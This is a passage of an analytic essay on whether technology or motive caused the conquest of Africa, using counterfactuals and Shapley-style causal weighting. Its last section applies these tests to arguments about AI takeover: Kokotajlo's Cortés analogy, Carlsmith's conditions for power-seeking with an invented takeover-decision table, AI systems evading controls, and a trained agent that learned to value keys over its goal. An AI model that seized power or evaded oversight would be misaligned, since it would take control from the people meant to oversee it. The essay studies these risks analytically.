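| Import prices | −0.68% | −1.06% |
| Export volume | 3.14% | 2.23% |
| Purchasing power of exports | 4.65% | 4.96% |
| Share of growth due to prices | 32% | 55% |

At these rates, the purchasing power of exports grew more than fourfold in British West Africa and nearly fivefold in French West Africa. If prices had stayed constant, the same growth in volume would only have doubled the purchasing power of French West Africa's exports. This comparison probably understates the importance of prices, because higher prices encouraged Africans to produce more.

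This contradicts Hopkins's argument that the terms of trade had turned against West African producers before the scramble. He relied on palm oil, whose relative price did fall, but the relative prices of groundnuts and gum rose until the mid-1880s. In his account, falling revenues led to conflict among Africans and to new tolls on trade, and European merchants then wanted their governments to intervene. Either account could be right about the motive, because V, the value of annexing a territory over leaving it alone, can rise when the trade becomes more valuable or when merchants fear losing it.

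French merchants could buy groundnuts without France ruling the people who grew them, so the value of the trade was not the value of annexation. If annexation would have protected a tenth of the trade from tolls or rivals, a fivefold boom in the trade would have made annexation five times as valuable, but if the trade was already safe, the boom would have added little to the value of annexation.

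French spending is better evidence that trade influenced policy. In the 1850s France rebuilt a fort at Podor and built another at Médine to break Moorish control of the gum trade. As the groundnut trade grew in the 1860s, France built forts at Boffa, Boké and Benty and spent less on the coasts farther south and east, where trade was shrinking. Officials who cared only about prestige would have had less reason to choose fort sites according to trade.

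West Africa also mattered more to France than to Britain. In the 1880s it supplied 15.4 percent of the exports from France's colonial possessions and 1.1 percent of those from Britain's, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada and Australia. Frankema and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why France took the initiative in the interior. They describe the French share as growing, but in their own figures it fell from 13.0 percent in the 1860s to 9.4 percent in the 1870s, the decade in which the French government prepared its advance inland. Prices of gum and groundnuts also collapsed briefly in 1877. Ministers therefore didn't decide at the height of the boom, though they may have disregarded a few bad years.

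### Costs or benefits?

The French advance from Senegal is a fairly good test of whether cheaper conquest leads states to act on motives they already have. In the 1850s the governor of Senegal, Louis Faidherbe, proposed linking Senegal, the Niger and Algeria. The cost seemed insurmountable at the time, and wars in Mexico and Indochina diverted the government in the 1860s. France returned to the plan between 1876 and 1879. The motive preceded the decision by about twenty years, which fits that explanation.

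But trade with Senegal had also grown in those twenty years, and defeat by Prussia in 1870–71 had left French politicians eager to restore national prestige. Frankema and colleagues conclude that falling costs and rising revenues together narrowed the gap until the partition became "politically defensible". They admit that nobody can formally test whether France would have invaded without the price boom. They also measure only the revenues, and for falling costs they cite the familiar examples of gunboats, Maxim guns and quinine.

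The two sides of the calculation are easier to separate after 1885. West Africa's terms of trade fell from the mid-1880s until 1939, yet Europeans conquered most of the interior early in that decline, so rising prices cannot explain this later stage. Governments may still have expected wealth, since French officials had greatly exaggerated the gold of the western Sudan and export volumes kept growing. Cheap conquest and the fear of rivals seem better explanations, particularly as French campaigns themselves reduced exports from the region for a time.

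The boom also explains less outside West Africa. East Africa's improving terms of trade depended entirely on ivory. Imports from British East Africa were worth just over £3 million in the 1890s, compared with nearly £25 million from British West Africa, but Britain still took Kenya and Uganda.

Whether costs or benefits changed is a separate question from whether technology or motive changed, because new technology can raise the benefits of conquest as well as lower its costs. Steamships made freight cheaper as well as campaigns, and Frankema and colleagues attribute more than half of the growth in world trade between 1870 and 1914 to falling trade costs. Similarly, a territory hundreds of kilometres inland was worth more if someone could build a railway to it. A historian who finds that V rose has therefore not shown that technology was unimportant.

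### Officers who did not ask

A common objection is that no government did this calculation. French officers in the western Sudan repeatedly conquered territory without clear permission from Paris. An officer could win promotion or fame from a victory and didn't pay for the campaign, so comparing the national cost with the national benefit would not predict his decision.

The rule can still describe him if V, c and L are his own gains and losses. Technology may matter even more in this case. An officer who needs 10,000 men must ask his government for them, and it can refuse, but if he needs only 500, he may already have them in his garrison. When conquest takes fewer men, the decision can therefore move from a cabinet that weighs the costs to an officer who has little need to weigh them.

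The government then has to decide only whether to keep the territory. In the example, it would never order the conquest of a territory worth 1, because the expected return is −0.3. But once an officer has taken the territory, the money for the campaign is already spent, so keeping the territory is worth 1 minus the cost of holding it. If that cost is less than 1, the government gains by keeping a territory it would not have chosen to conquer.

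The objection does weaken explanations that infer annexations directly from trade figures. If officers made the decisions, a boom in groundnuts mattered only so far as it affected their careers or made the government in Paris more willing to forgive them.

### Conquests that other people paid for

The rule includes only the costs that decision-makers in London or Paris bore. Africans bore most of the others. They died defending their countries, carried the invaders' supplies, and later paid taxes to the colonial governments, which also used forced labour to build roads and railways. Egypt paid for most of the conquest of the Sudan.

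A government can therefore lower its own threshold without any new technology. Suppose a conquest costs 4 in total, and the government finds someone else to pay 3. With the old weapons and chance of success, the threshold falls from 10 to 4, and the number of annexations rises from two to eight. This is the row of the table in which only the cost falls. A historian who saw only the government's accounts could easily credit quinine or the Maxim gun with a saving that came from recruiting poorly paid African soldiers.

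To separate the two, she would have to count everyone's costs. Conquest had become cheaper if the total number of soldiers and porters per campaign fell, but if Europeans only made up a smaller part of the army, as Cohen found for the French in West Africa, they had shifted the cost to others. Both probably happened. Shifting costs cannot fully explain the timing, because the Portuguese had been doing it in Angola for centuries.

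### Motives that produced the means

The example also leaves out the cost of acquiring the new technology. The government's total expected gain from the twelve territories is 1.5 with the old technology and 56.1 with the new, so it would pay up to 54.6 for the new technology. If every territory were worth only 1, it would pay nothing. A strong enough motive can therefore lead a government to acquire the means of satisfying it, which is the other half of Headrick's model.

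Imperial motives produced some of the means of conquest used in Africa. The British built a railway across the Nubian desert to conquer the Sudan, and would not have built it without that motive. From about 1860 they also planted cinchona trees in India, largely to secure a cheap supply of quinine for their soldiers and subjects there. Imperial motives in Asia thus improved the means available in Africa.

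Guns are different because ambitions in Africa did little to bring about the rifle. *Imperialism and Technology* describes the revolution in firearms as a by-product of the Industrial Revolution and of wars and rivalries among Europeans and Americans. European armies would have bought breech-loaders to fight one another even if Africa had not existed. However, rivalry in Europe contributed both to the rifle and to the wish for colonies.

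This limits which counterfactuals make sense. A historian cannot remove all rivalry between European states and keep their arsenals as they were in 1880, but she can keep the arsenals and ask what would have happened if governments had cared less about Africa, because the rifles existed for other reasons. She can't keep the desert railway in the same way, since it existed only because someone had already decided to conquer the Sudan.

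## Deciding whether capability and motive can be given causal shares

When technology and motive both help to raise the number of annexations, as they can in the twelve-territory example, readers want to know how much each contributed. A writer who says technology was 60 percent of the cause could mean that 60 percent fewer territories would have fallen without it, that it accounts for 60 percent of the differences between territories that fell and those that didn't, or only that the writer thinks it mattered rather more than anything else. These are different claims, and for some outcomes no percentage makes sense.

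### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained when such percentages make sense in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006), first published in 1974. If two men build a wall by both laying bricks, each man's contribution can be measured by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, neither builds any part alone, and comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would not show who did more. For the same reason, Lewontin thinks it absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water.

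The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer because gravity pulls on the particle's mass equally hard whether or not the particle carries a charge, so they can calculate each force separately and add the two together.

Conquest resembles a wall that one person builds with mortar mixed by another. Capability and motive can't be given separate shares of the result because each depends on the other to have any effect. Rifles can't contribute to a conquest in Africa while they stay in a Paris arsenal, and a minister can't act on his ambitions there without an army that can survive the journey.

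### Four probabilities

Suppose a territory's chance of annexation depends only on whether a European power has modern weapons, medicine and transport, and on whether its government strongly wants the territory. The figures below are invented.

| | No strong motive | Strong motive |
|---|---|---|
| No capability | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Capability | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The 0.20 is well above zero because an officer or a company may take a territory that no government particularly wants.

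When both factors are present, removing capability lowers the chance of conquest from 0.60 to 0.05, a 92 percent reduction. Removing the motive instead lowers it to 0.20, a 67 percent reduction. Each percentage is correct on its own, but they add up to 158 percent, so they cannot be shares of one whole.

The calculation can also start from a territory with neither factor. Adding capability alone raises its chance of conquest by 0.18, and adding a motive alone raises it by 0.03. Adding both raises it by 0.58, so an increase of 0.37 occurs only when the two are combined.

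If the chance with both factors had been 0.23, there would have been no such remainder. Capability would have added 0.18 with or without the motive, and a historian could fairly have said that capability supplied 86 percent of the rise. Lewontin allows the same exception for genes and environment when their effects are additive.

Whether two factors interact also depends on whether one measures their effects as ratios or as differences, and neither scale is the correct one. Capability multiplies the chance of annexation by 10 where the motive is weak and by 12 where it is strong. The motive multiplies it by 2.5 without capability and by 3 with it. As a ratio, each factor's effect is therefore nearly the same whatever the level of the other, but when measured as a difference, most of the rise depends on the two being combined.

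### Splitting the joint effect

Anyone who wants shares that add up to 100 percent has to divide the 0.37 between the factors. A common method is from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the factors in every possible order and gives each factor its average contribution across those orders.

With two factors there are two orders. Capability contributes 0.18 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes after the motive, so its Shapley value is 0.365. The motive contributes 0.03 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.215. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.58, of which capability's share is 63 percent and the motive's is 37 percent. A writer could use this method to defend the claim that "technology was 60 percent of the cause."

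| Figure | Capability | Motive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 0.55 | 0.40 | How much lower would the chance have been without this factor, given the other? |
| Gain when added alone | 0.18 | 0.03 | How much would this factor have done without the other? |
| Shapley value | 0.365 | 0.215 | What does this factor add on average over both orders? |

With two factors, the Shapley value splits the joint effect of 0.37 equally. This rule of fairness suits business partners, who have to agree on some division of a profit, but no archival evidence could show that half of a joint effect was due to the rifles.

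The Shapley value also depends on how the historian lists the factors. Suppose she splits capability into weapons and medicine, and neither has any effect without the other. The chances with and without capability as a whole stay the same, but capability's combined share rises from 63 to 74 percent. If she instead splits it into breech-loaders and Maxim guns, either of which would have the full effect alone, the combined share falls to 52 percent.

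### Annexations that count twice

The percentages of cases that epidemiologists attribute to different causes often add up to more than 100, and a model Kenneth Rothman published in 1976 explains why. He described diseases as the result of sufficient causes, each made up of several component causes, much as Mackie had described the house fire. Teachers usually draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices, and a person falls ill when one pie is complete.

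Suppose that 100 territories face a capable power that strongly wants them, and 60 of them fall. The 60 annexations might divide up like this:

| What the annexation required | Annexations |
|---|---|
| Neither capability nor a strong motive | 2 |
| A strong motive only | 3 |
| Capability only | 18 |
| Both | 37 |

The attributable fraction of a factor is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. Without capability, 55 of the 60 annexations (92 percent) would not have occurred. Without the motive, 40 (67 percent) would not have occurred. The 37 annexations that required both factors count towards both fractions, so the fractions add up to more than 100 percent. If ten conditions were each necessary in every case, their fractions would add up to 1,000 percent.

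The total can also be less than 100 percent. If two motives overdetermined every annexation, both of their fractions would be zero.

The 92 percent describes the 60 territories as a group and does not mean that capability contributed 92 percent of the cause of each annexation. On these figures, capability was indispensable in 55 territories and made no difference in the other five. There is a 92 percent chance that a territory picked at random from the 60 would have escaped annexation if the power had lacked capability.

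### Shares of variation

Statistical studies usually report how much of the variation between cases a factor accounts for. Ertan and colleagues, for example, say that their model explains over half of the variation in whether Europeans colonised a country. Lewontin's main argument is that such figures do not measure causes. Researchers who can't divide one person's height between genes and environment divide up the variation in a population instead, and hardly notice that this answers a different question.

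The following table shows the problem. It uses the four probabilities from before and changes only how common each factor is, assuming the two factors occur independently. The last three columns give shares of the variation in territories' chances of annexation.

| Territories facing a capable power | Territories strongly wanted | Due to capability | Due to motive | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
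| 50% | 50% | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, every territory has at least one power that strongly wants it, so differences in motive cannot explain why some territories were more likely to fall than others. This would be true even if motive were necessary for conquest.

The third row is a little like the 1890s, when nearly every power in Africa had rifles and quinine. The second row is more like the whole century, if we assume that most territories had at least one power that wanted them throughout. A historian of the 1890s and a historian of the whole century could therefore rank the two factors in opposite orders while agreeing on what each factor does.

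Lewontin himself was concerned with heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Even when a trait has a heritability of 100 percent in one population, a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait. For example, phenylketonuria is an inborn error of metabolism, but a special diet prevents most of the harm it causes.

Knowing a factor's share of the variation is not enough to predict how the variation would change if that factor stopped varying. In the first row, differences in motive account for 22 percent of the variation, yet the variation would grow by 42 percent if every territory became strongly wanted, because capability makes a bigger difference where the motive is strong. Lewontin shows that variation can also grow when a population becomes genetically uniform.

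The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability estimates against this criticism. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Sesardic and Lewontin disagree partly because they have different purposes and concepts of genetic causation. A share of variation does explain why the cases in one particular population differed from one another.

### Should historians weigh causes at all?

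E. H. Carr, who had no time for counterfactuals, nevertheless wrote that "every historical argument revolves around the question of the priority of causes". Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defends the practice of weighing causes with a definition that does rely on counterfactuals:

strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative the historian compares it with, and W is the background, which she keeps the same. E is the resulting level of the effect, or the probability of the effect if it either happens or doesn't.

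By this definition, capability has a strength of 0.55 when there is a strong motive and 0.18 when there isn't. Northcott accepts that one cause can have several strengths, because a strength is always relative to a particular background. In his example of the rise of the Nazis, he supposes that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. The probability would have been 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the anti-Semitism. The strengths are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which makes unemployment the strongest of the three causes. Each strength is well defined, even though they add up to 1.8.

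This answers an old objection that how strong causes look depends on the order in which we remove them. Capability accounts for 0.55 if we remove it first and 0.18 if we remove it second, while the motive accounts for 0.40 if removed first and only 0.03 if removed second. Northcott's definition treats both factors alike, since each is strong when the other is present and weaker when it is absent. He and Lewontin disagree less than it may seem, because Lewontin denies that a joint effect can be divided into parts and Northcott doesn't try to divide it.

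Northcott's definition also undermines some common arguments for ranking one cause above another. If neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon at Waterloo without the other, the two armies were equally strong causes of his defeat, even if the British had far more men. The historian A. H. M. Jones ranked the barbarian invasions above internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall partly because the invasions had produced some of the decay. Northcott replies that coming earlier in a causal chain does not make a cause stronger. The same objection would apply to ranking technology above motive on the basis of Headrick's argument that new means can create or strengthen a motive.

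In *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, Maar (2014) examines three reasons for using counterfactuals and finds only one convincing, that they help to weigh causes. In one of his examples, Diane Kunz argued that if John F. Kennedy had lived, he would have taken the United States into the Vietnam War much as Lyndon Johnson did. If so, Johnson's leadership mattered less than the wider context of the Cold War. In another, Mark Almond argued that a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev would have kept the Soviet Union going longer, which would mean that Gorbachev's actions mattered a great deal.

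Both conclusions depend on who is imagined in the leader's place. Johnson would have mattered much more compared with a president determined to leave Vietnam, and Gorbachev might have mattered less compared with another sincere reformer. French ambition in Africa likewise looks more important if the alternative is a France with no interest in colonies than if it is a France that wanted them slightly less.

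William Dray concluded from such cases that judgements about the relative importance of causes are subjective. Martin (1982) calls his arguments the best defence of that view in print, and accepts that Dray has shown that historians often use causal language in a covertly moral way. Northcott agrees that a historian's values may influence her choice of alternative, but argues that once she has chosen, the strength of a cause is as objective as the velocity of one ship relative to another.

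Raymond Martin later offered his own definition of importance in a 1989 book. Roughly, one cause is more important than another if events would have departed further from their actual course without the first than without the second. He added the condition that an unnecessary cause can never be more important than a necessary one. Northcott rejects this condition because a necessary cause may raise the probability of an outcome only from 0 to 0.1, while an unnecessary one raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. The objection seems right, since a safe landing place might be necessary for conquering some territory and still do little to make the conquest likely.

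Northcott's definition is limited because it measures how much difference a cause made, which is not always the same as whether it was a cause. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* argues that historians who ask "what if?" are really looking for difference makers, and that this suits their purposes better. But overdetermined motives all get a strength of zero, just as they all fail the simple counterfactual test, and a strength of zero is no reason to rank them below quinine.

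### Where the probabilities come from

The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. To estimate how likely annexation was with a motive but without capability, a historian has to look at similar cases, and the answer depends on which cases she considers similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Northcott thinks historians seldom disagree about the choice of cases in practice, but for the conquest of Africa that choice could decide whether capability or motive ranks higher.

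In the eight cases compared earlier, invaders with a motive but no lead in weapons won two wars out of four. If a historian used that rate, 0.5, instead of the 0.05 in the table, removing capability would lower the chance of annexation by only 17 percent, and motive would rank well above capability. Motive ranks higher for any estimate above 0.20. But none of those four invaders faced a disease barrier, so they are a poor guide to the malarial interior, where 0.05 may be more accurate.

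### When a ranking makes sense

Some philosophers prefer more modest claims. Desmond (2004), in *Reading Interrogations #7. Causal Primacy*, quotes Andrew Levine, Elliott Sober and Erik Olin Wright as recommending that discussion move "away from causal primacy to causal importance". Importance, unlike primacy, can belong to several causes at once.

A historian can still rank two causes if she states what she is comparing each of them with, how far she is changing it, and which cases she has in mind. A claim that meets these conditions might be:

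*Among the tropical African territories that European powers held by 1900, going back to the weapons, medicine and transport of 1830 would have prevented more annexations than going back to the ambitions of 1830.*

The counterfactual evidence on quinine, steamers and guns makes this claim plausible, but it could be false if officers and companies would have taken few territories without the backing of more ambitious governments.

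Rifles and ambitions have no common unit, so a historian's ranking of capability and motive depends on how large a change she imagines in each. Capability will look decisive if she compares the loss of all modern weapons and medicine with a slight cooling of French ambition, but motive will look decisive if she compares the replacement of Maxim guns by rifles with the end of all European interest in Africa. Changing both factors by the amount they actually changed between two dates makes the comparison less arbitrary, although a different pair of dates may give a different ranking.

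Ranking causes by how much variation they explain across many cases does not measure their shares of responsibility for one event. If a study found that capability explained 90 percent of the variation in annexations, it would not follow that British weapons were 90 percent responsible for the fall of Benin in 1897. The percentage depends on which territories the study covers. If all of them had faced modern armies, capability would have explained none of the variation, although the same soldiers would have taken Benin with the same guns. Similarly, if motive explained only 6 percent of the variation, it would not follow that the ministers and officers behind the expedition bore only 6 percent of the blame. Their blame depends on what they knew and chose to do, which cannot be learned from the differences between Benin and other territories.

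## Applying the tests to arguments from conquest to AI takeover

Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that highly capable AI systems would take control of society from humans, and several cite past conquests as evidence. The claim "capability would cause an AI takeover" is as ambiguous as "technology caused the conquest of Africa". It can mean that capability would make takeover possible, that it would make takeover likely because of motives AI systems already have, or that it would give them the motive. An AI system's "motive" here means whatever guides its choice between plans, whether or not it feels anything.

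If capability only makes takeover possible, it is a necessary cause or an enabling condition. To support this reading, researchers need evidence of what AI systems can do and of what humans could do to stop them. They don't need to know what any system is inclined to do, just as an engineer can measure how fast a rifle fires without knowing whether French officials want to conquer the upper Niger.

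If capability makes takeover likely, some AI systems must already have a motive that they don't act on while an attempt would probably fail. In the example of the twelve territories, easier conquest also relied on an existing motive. Researchers can look for such a motive in a system by keeping its training the same and changing how easily it could evade its controls. If it tries to evade them more often when evasion is easier, it probably already had the motive.

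The idea that capability brings the motive resembles Headrick's suggestion that new means can awaken an ambition. A system that plans well might seek money, computers and freedom from interference because they help with almost any task. To test this, researchers would compare weaker and stronger systems and see whether systems begin to seek control as they become more capable. Even a clear pattern could mislead them, because the training that makes a system better at long tasks may also make it readier to break rules to finish them. Ability and motive would then rise together without either causing the other.

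### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), the best-known argument from conquest, uses sixteenth-century cases to answer people who thought an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within two years he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with a thousand or so European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

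Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place and its own leaders are fighting one another. He thinks it needs only a modest advantage over its opponents in technology and cunning. He infers that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though they may be suggestive.

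Kokotajlo does not think technology was sufficient to conquer Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over. He guesses that the missing factor was the Spaniards' experience of conquest, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. But his thought experiment changes more than the men's experience. The local warriors might have had no wish to rule Mexico, and they could not have claimed to speak for a powerful foreign king. Their failure would not show which of these differences was responsible.

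The army that took the Aztec capital was also large. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly one percent of his army. Kokotajlo sees this as part of the lesson, and suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, after which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

### Was it disease?

The main objection came from readers, including Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, who argued that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed a huge part of the American population, and in Peru an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas and where Europeans did not conquer the interior until the late nineteenth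 century. If disease explains the difference, the conquests provide little evidence of what a slight lead in technology can do.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won without help from disease. In Mexico, he added, Cortés had allied himself with the city of Tlaxcala before smallpox struck, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even a 90 percent loss of population would have left the Spaniards outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. Kokotajlo also argued that if fever kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there doesn't show that their other advantages were too small.

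Barnett did not accept the arithmetic, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its government and its army's chain of command. Kokotajlo partly conceded, adding a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", though he thought such times were common. After reading several histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

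The early alliance with Tlaxcala is good evidence that Cortés did not need smallpox to find allies, but weaker evidence that he could have taken the capital without it. Albuquerque's victories are less relevant because he captured ports rather than empires. That leaves only Mexico and Peru as conquests of very large societies. Disease was present in both, so comparing them cannot show whether it was necessary. Portuguese armies in Africa later in the century had guns and allies and still failed. Their failure refutes the idea that a modest lead is reliably enough, but Kokotajlo claims only that it is occasionally enough.

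### Where the analogy leaves the motive

So far the tests have addressed only whether a takeover could succeed. Kokotajlo says little about motive, stating only that Cortés aimed to conquer the Aztec empire and Pizarro the Inca empire. Their ambition belongs to the causal field of his question, which is reasonable when the question is why they won. But he chose his three cases because the men were conquerors, so the cases cannot show how often someone with the same ships and guns would have preferred to trade. They support the claim that capability makes takeover possible, but they could support the claim that it makes takeover likely only with separate evidence that AI systems have a motive.

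Other uses of the analogy have the same gap, though some writers notice it. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* repeats the point that a slight superiority can be enough with the right allies. It also highlights Cortés's Catholicism and concludes that people would need to understand an AI system's ideology.

A military coup may be a closer precedent than a conquest, because soldiers work for the state they overthrow, as AI systems work for the people who deploy them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule, to show how quickly an established government can lose control. It notes that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AI agent might one day organise something similar remotely. The example is a problem for explanations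 of takeover based on capability. Chile's armed forces had weapons throughout those 46 years, so having them cannot explain why the coup came in 1973 rather than 1953.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from the history of the strong preying on the weak, from Viking raiders to feudal lords. He asks what a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans, would do if it gave no weight to human welfare. In his simplest model, it wants zinc, which humans own. It would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it, so it trades if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft.

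Thompson then supposes that humans cannot threaten to punish a superintelligence. If several superintelligences compete and people can move between them, each has a reason not to drive people away by taking too much. A patient superintelligence that rules everybody still does better by leaving people enough to keep producing. If the ruling superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea from a model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted system that humans can neither punish nor escape.

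This is a useful objection to the view that power and bad motives are together sufficient for catastrophe, but a much weaker one to the view that they are sufficient for takeover, since a ruler who takes only part of what people produce has still taken control. The argument also assumes that the superintelligence needs human labour. If machines could mine the zinc, people would gain little by threatening to stop work. The Congo also gives reason for doubt. Leopold owned it outright and stood to profit from its future output, yet forced rubber collection under his rule killed enormous numbers of people.

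### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the fullest account of the missing motive, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He says some of his earlier step-by-step estimates of the risk left the question too vague. Showing that an AI system has some reason to seek power is not enough, because it may have better reasons not to.

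He sorts the conditions into three groups. To meet the agency prerequisites, the system must be able to make plans and choose between them, its behaviour must follow from the chosen plan, and it must not abandon the plan halfway. It must also consider plans that involve seizing power, whereas someone sent to fetch coffee does not normally consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

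To meet the motivation prerequisites, the system must care about some result in the world over a long enough period. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, extra computers that take an hour to steal are no use to it. Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because customers want assistants that can run a project or a company. He is less sure about long time horizons, since many useful tasks are short.

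The incentive prerequisites compare the system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live on the run under another name. Her decision depends on five things:

- Ambition: how much she wants the money, given the life she would have to lead.
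- Inhibition: how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take.
- Satisfaction: how content she is with her job and salary.
- Chance of success: here, one half.
- Aversion to failure: how much she fears being caught.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but his factors fit a rule much like the one for annexation. If A is ambition, I inhibition, S satisfaction, F aversion to failure and p the chance of success, an AI system attempts takeover when

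p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile, (S + F) / (A − I + F). The numbers below are invented.

| System | A | I | F | S | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight ambition | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99% |
| Slight ambition, slight inhibition | 101 | 2 | 0 | 100 | Never attempts |
| Great ambition | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
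| Great ambition, strong inhibition | 200 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 67% |
| Great ambition, strong aversion to failure | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 75% |
| Great ambition, poor alternative | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25% |

A system in the first row behaves well while its chance of a successful takeover is 98 percent and attempts one when the chance reaches 99.5 percent, even though its motives haven't changed. Greater capability could therefore make takeover likely without creating any new motive, and good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

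### When takeover is very easy

Carlsmith finds what he calls the classic argument for AI risk in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It assumes an AI system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* shows why this assumption makes even a very weak motive sufficient. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. For example, a system with a rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it does not count as a lie. The system then only has to value takeover slightly more than the alternative.

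Bostrom's example is a system told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows that Bostrom imagines takeover involving almost no effort or risk for the system. If the attempt carried even a 1 percent risk that humans would shut the system down and destroy its paperclip, checking again would hardly seem worth it. This example is the first row of the table.

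If takeover is difficult, the argument depends on details about the system's motives. A system with only a few routes to takeover may be unable to avoid actions it is reluctant to take. Even an easy takeover may not be attractive. Someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want one he must first destroy with nuclear weapons. A person who wants to make a paperclip and spend the week with his family may stay home if conquest means a month away.

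Defenders of the classic argument sometimes reply that most possible motives would favour takeover. Carlsmith answers with an analogy he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, because its builders chose the arrangement. It is an open question whether AI companies can choose motives as reliably.

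Carlsmith still takes the danger seriously. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent could take over by itself if AI improved extremely fast. He thinks that may be avoidable, partly because other AI systems would be there to keep it in check. But those systems might join it or stop obeying humans for reasons of their own. He expects humanity will come to depend on AI systems either lacking the opportunity to seize power or choosing not to.

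In a comment on the 2024 essay, Barnett argued that an easy takeover is not necessarily rational. A very capable system could also grow rich by selling its services, so capability may raise the value of the lawful alternative as well as the chance that a takeover succeeds. In the table's terms, a takeover that is certain to succeed and worth 200 is not worth attempting if lawful trade is worth 199 and fighting would reduce the takeover's value by 2. He added that the world already has many powerful agents with different values, and that they attempt violent takeovers far less often than the classic argument would suggest.

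The partition of Africa is a reason to be careful with this argument, because the option to trade did not protect weaker societies once conquest took few resources and rivals were moving in. Trade may protect them better where courts and other states punish aggression, as Barnett assumes they would. Kokotajlo replied to him that people should also fear lawful takeovers, such as one in which AI systems win political influence and use it to do legal but disastrous things.

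### How AI systems differ from conquerors

Cortés was ambitious before he reached Mexico, and the Aztecs did nothing to make him so. An AI system gets its motives from training, in which developers reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, so the people at risk help to shape its motives. This is the most hopeful difference between the two cases, but training can go wrong. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. When it had plenty of keys available, it collected them and ignored the chests.

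*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that language models necessarily learn the patterns of human interaction from human writing, and that wars and colonialism are persistent features of human behaviour rather than departures from it. If so, an AI system might inherit something like a conqueror's motives, which would make the analogy with conquest closer. But a model that can describe a conquest convincingly may have no tendency to attempt one, so the argument needs evidence of how models behave.

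Builders can also change what an AI system is able to do. Carlsmith calls this "option control" and calls shaping the system's motives "motivation control". Societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. African rulers had some option control over European governments but almost no motivation control, whereas AI developers have both, at least for now. Option control probably becomes harder as systems improve, and Carlsmith expects that restraining a superintelligence would require the labour of other very capable AI systems.

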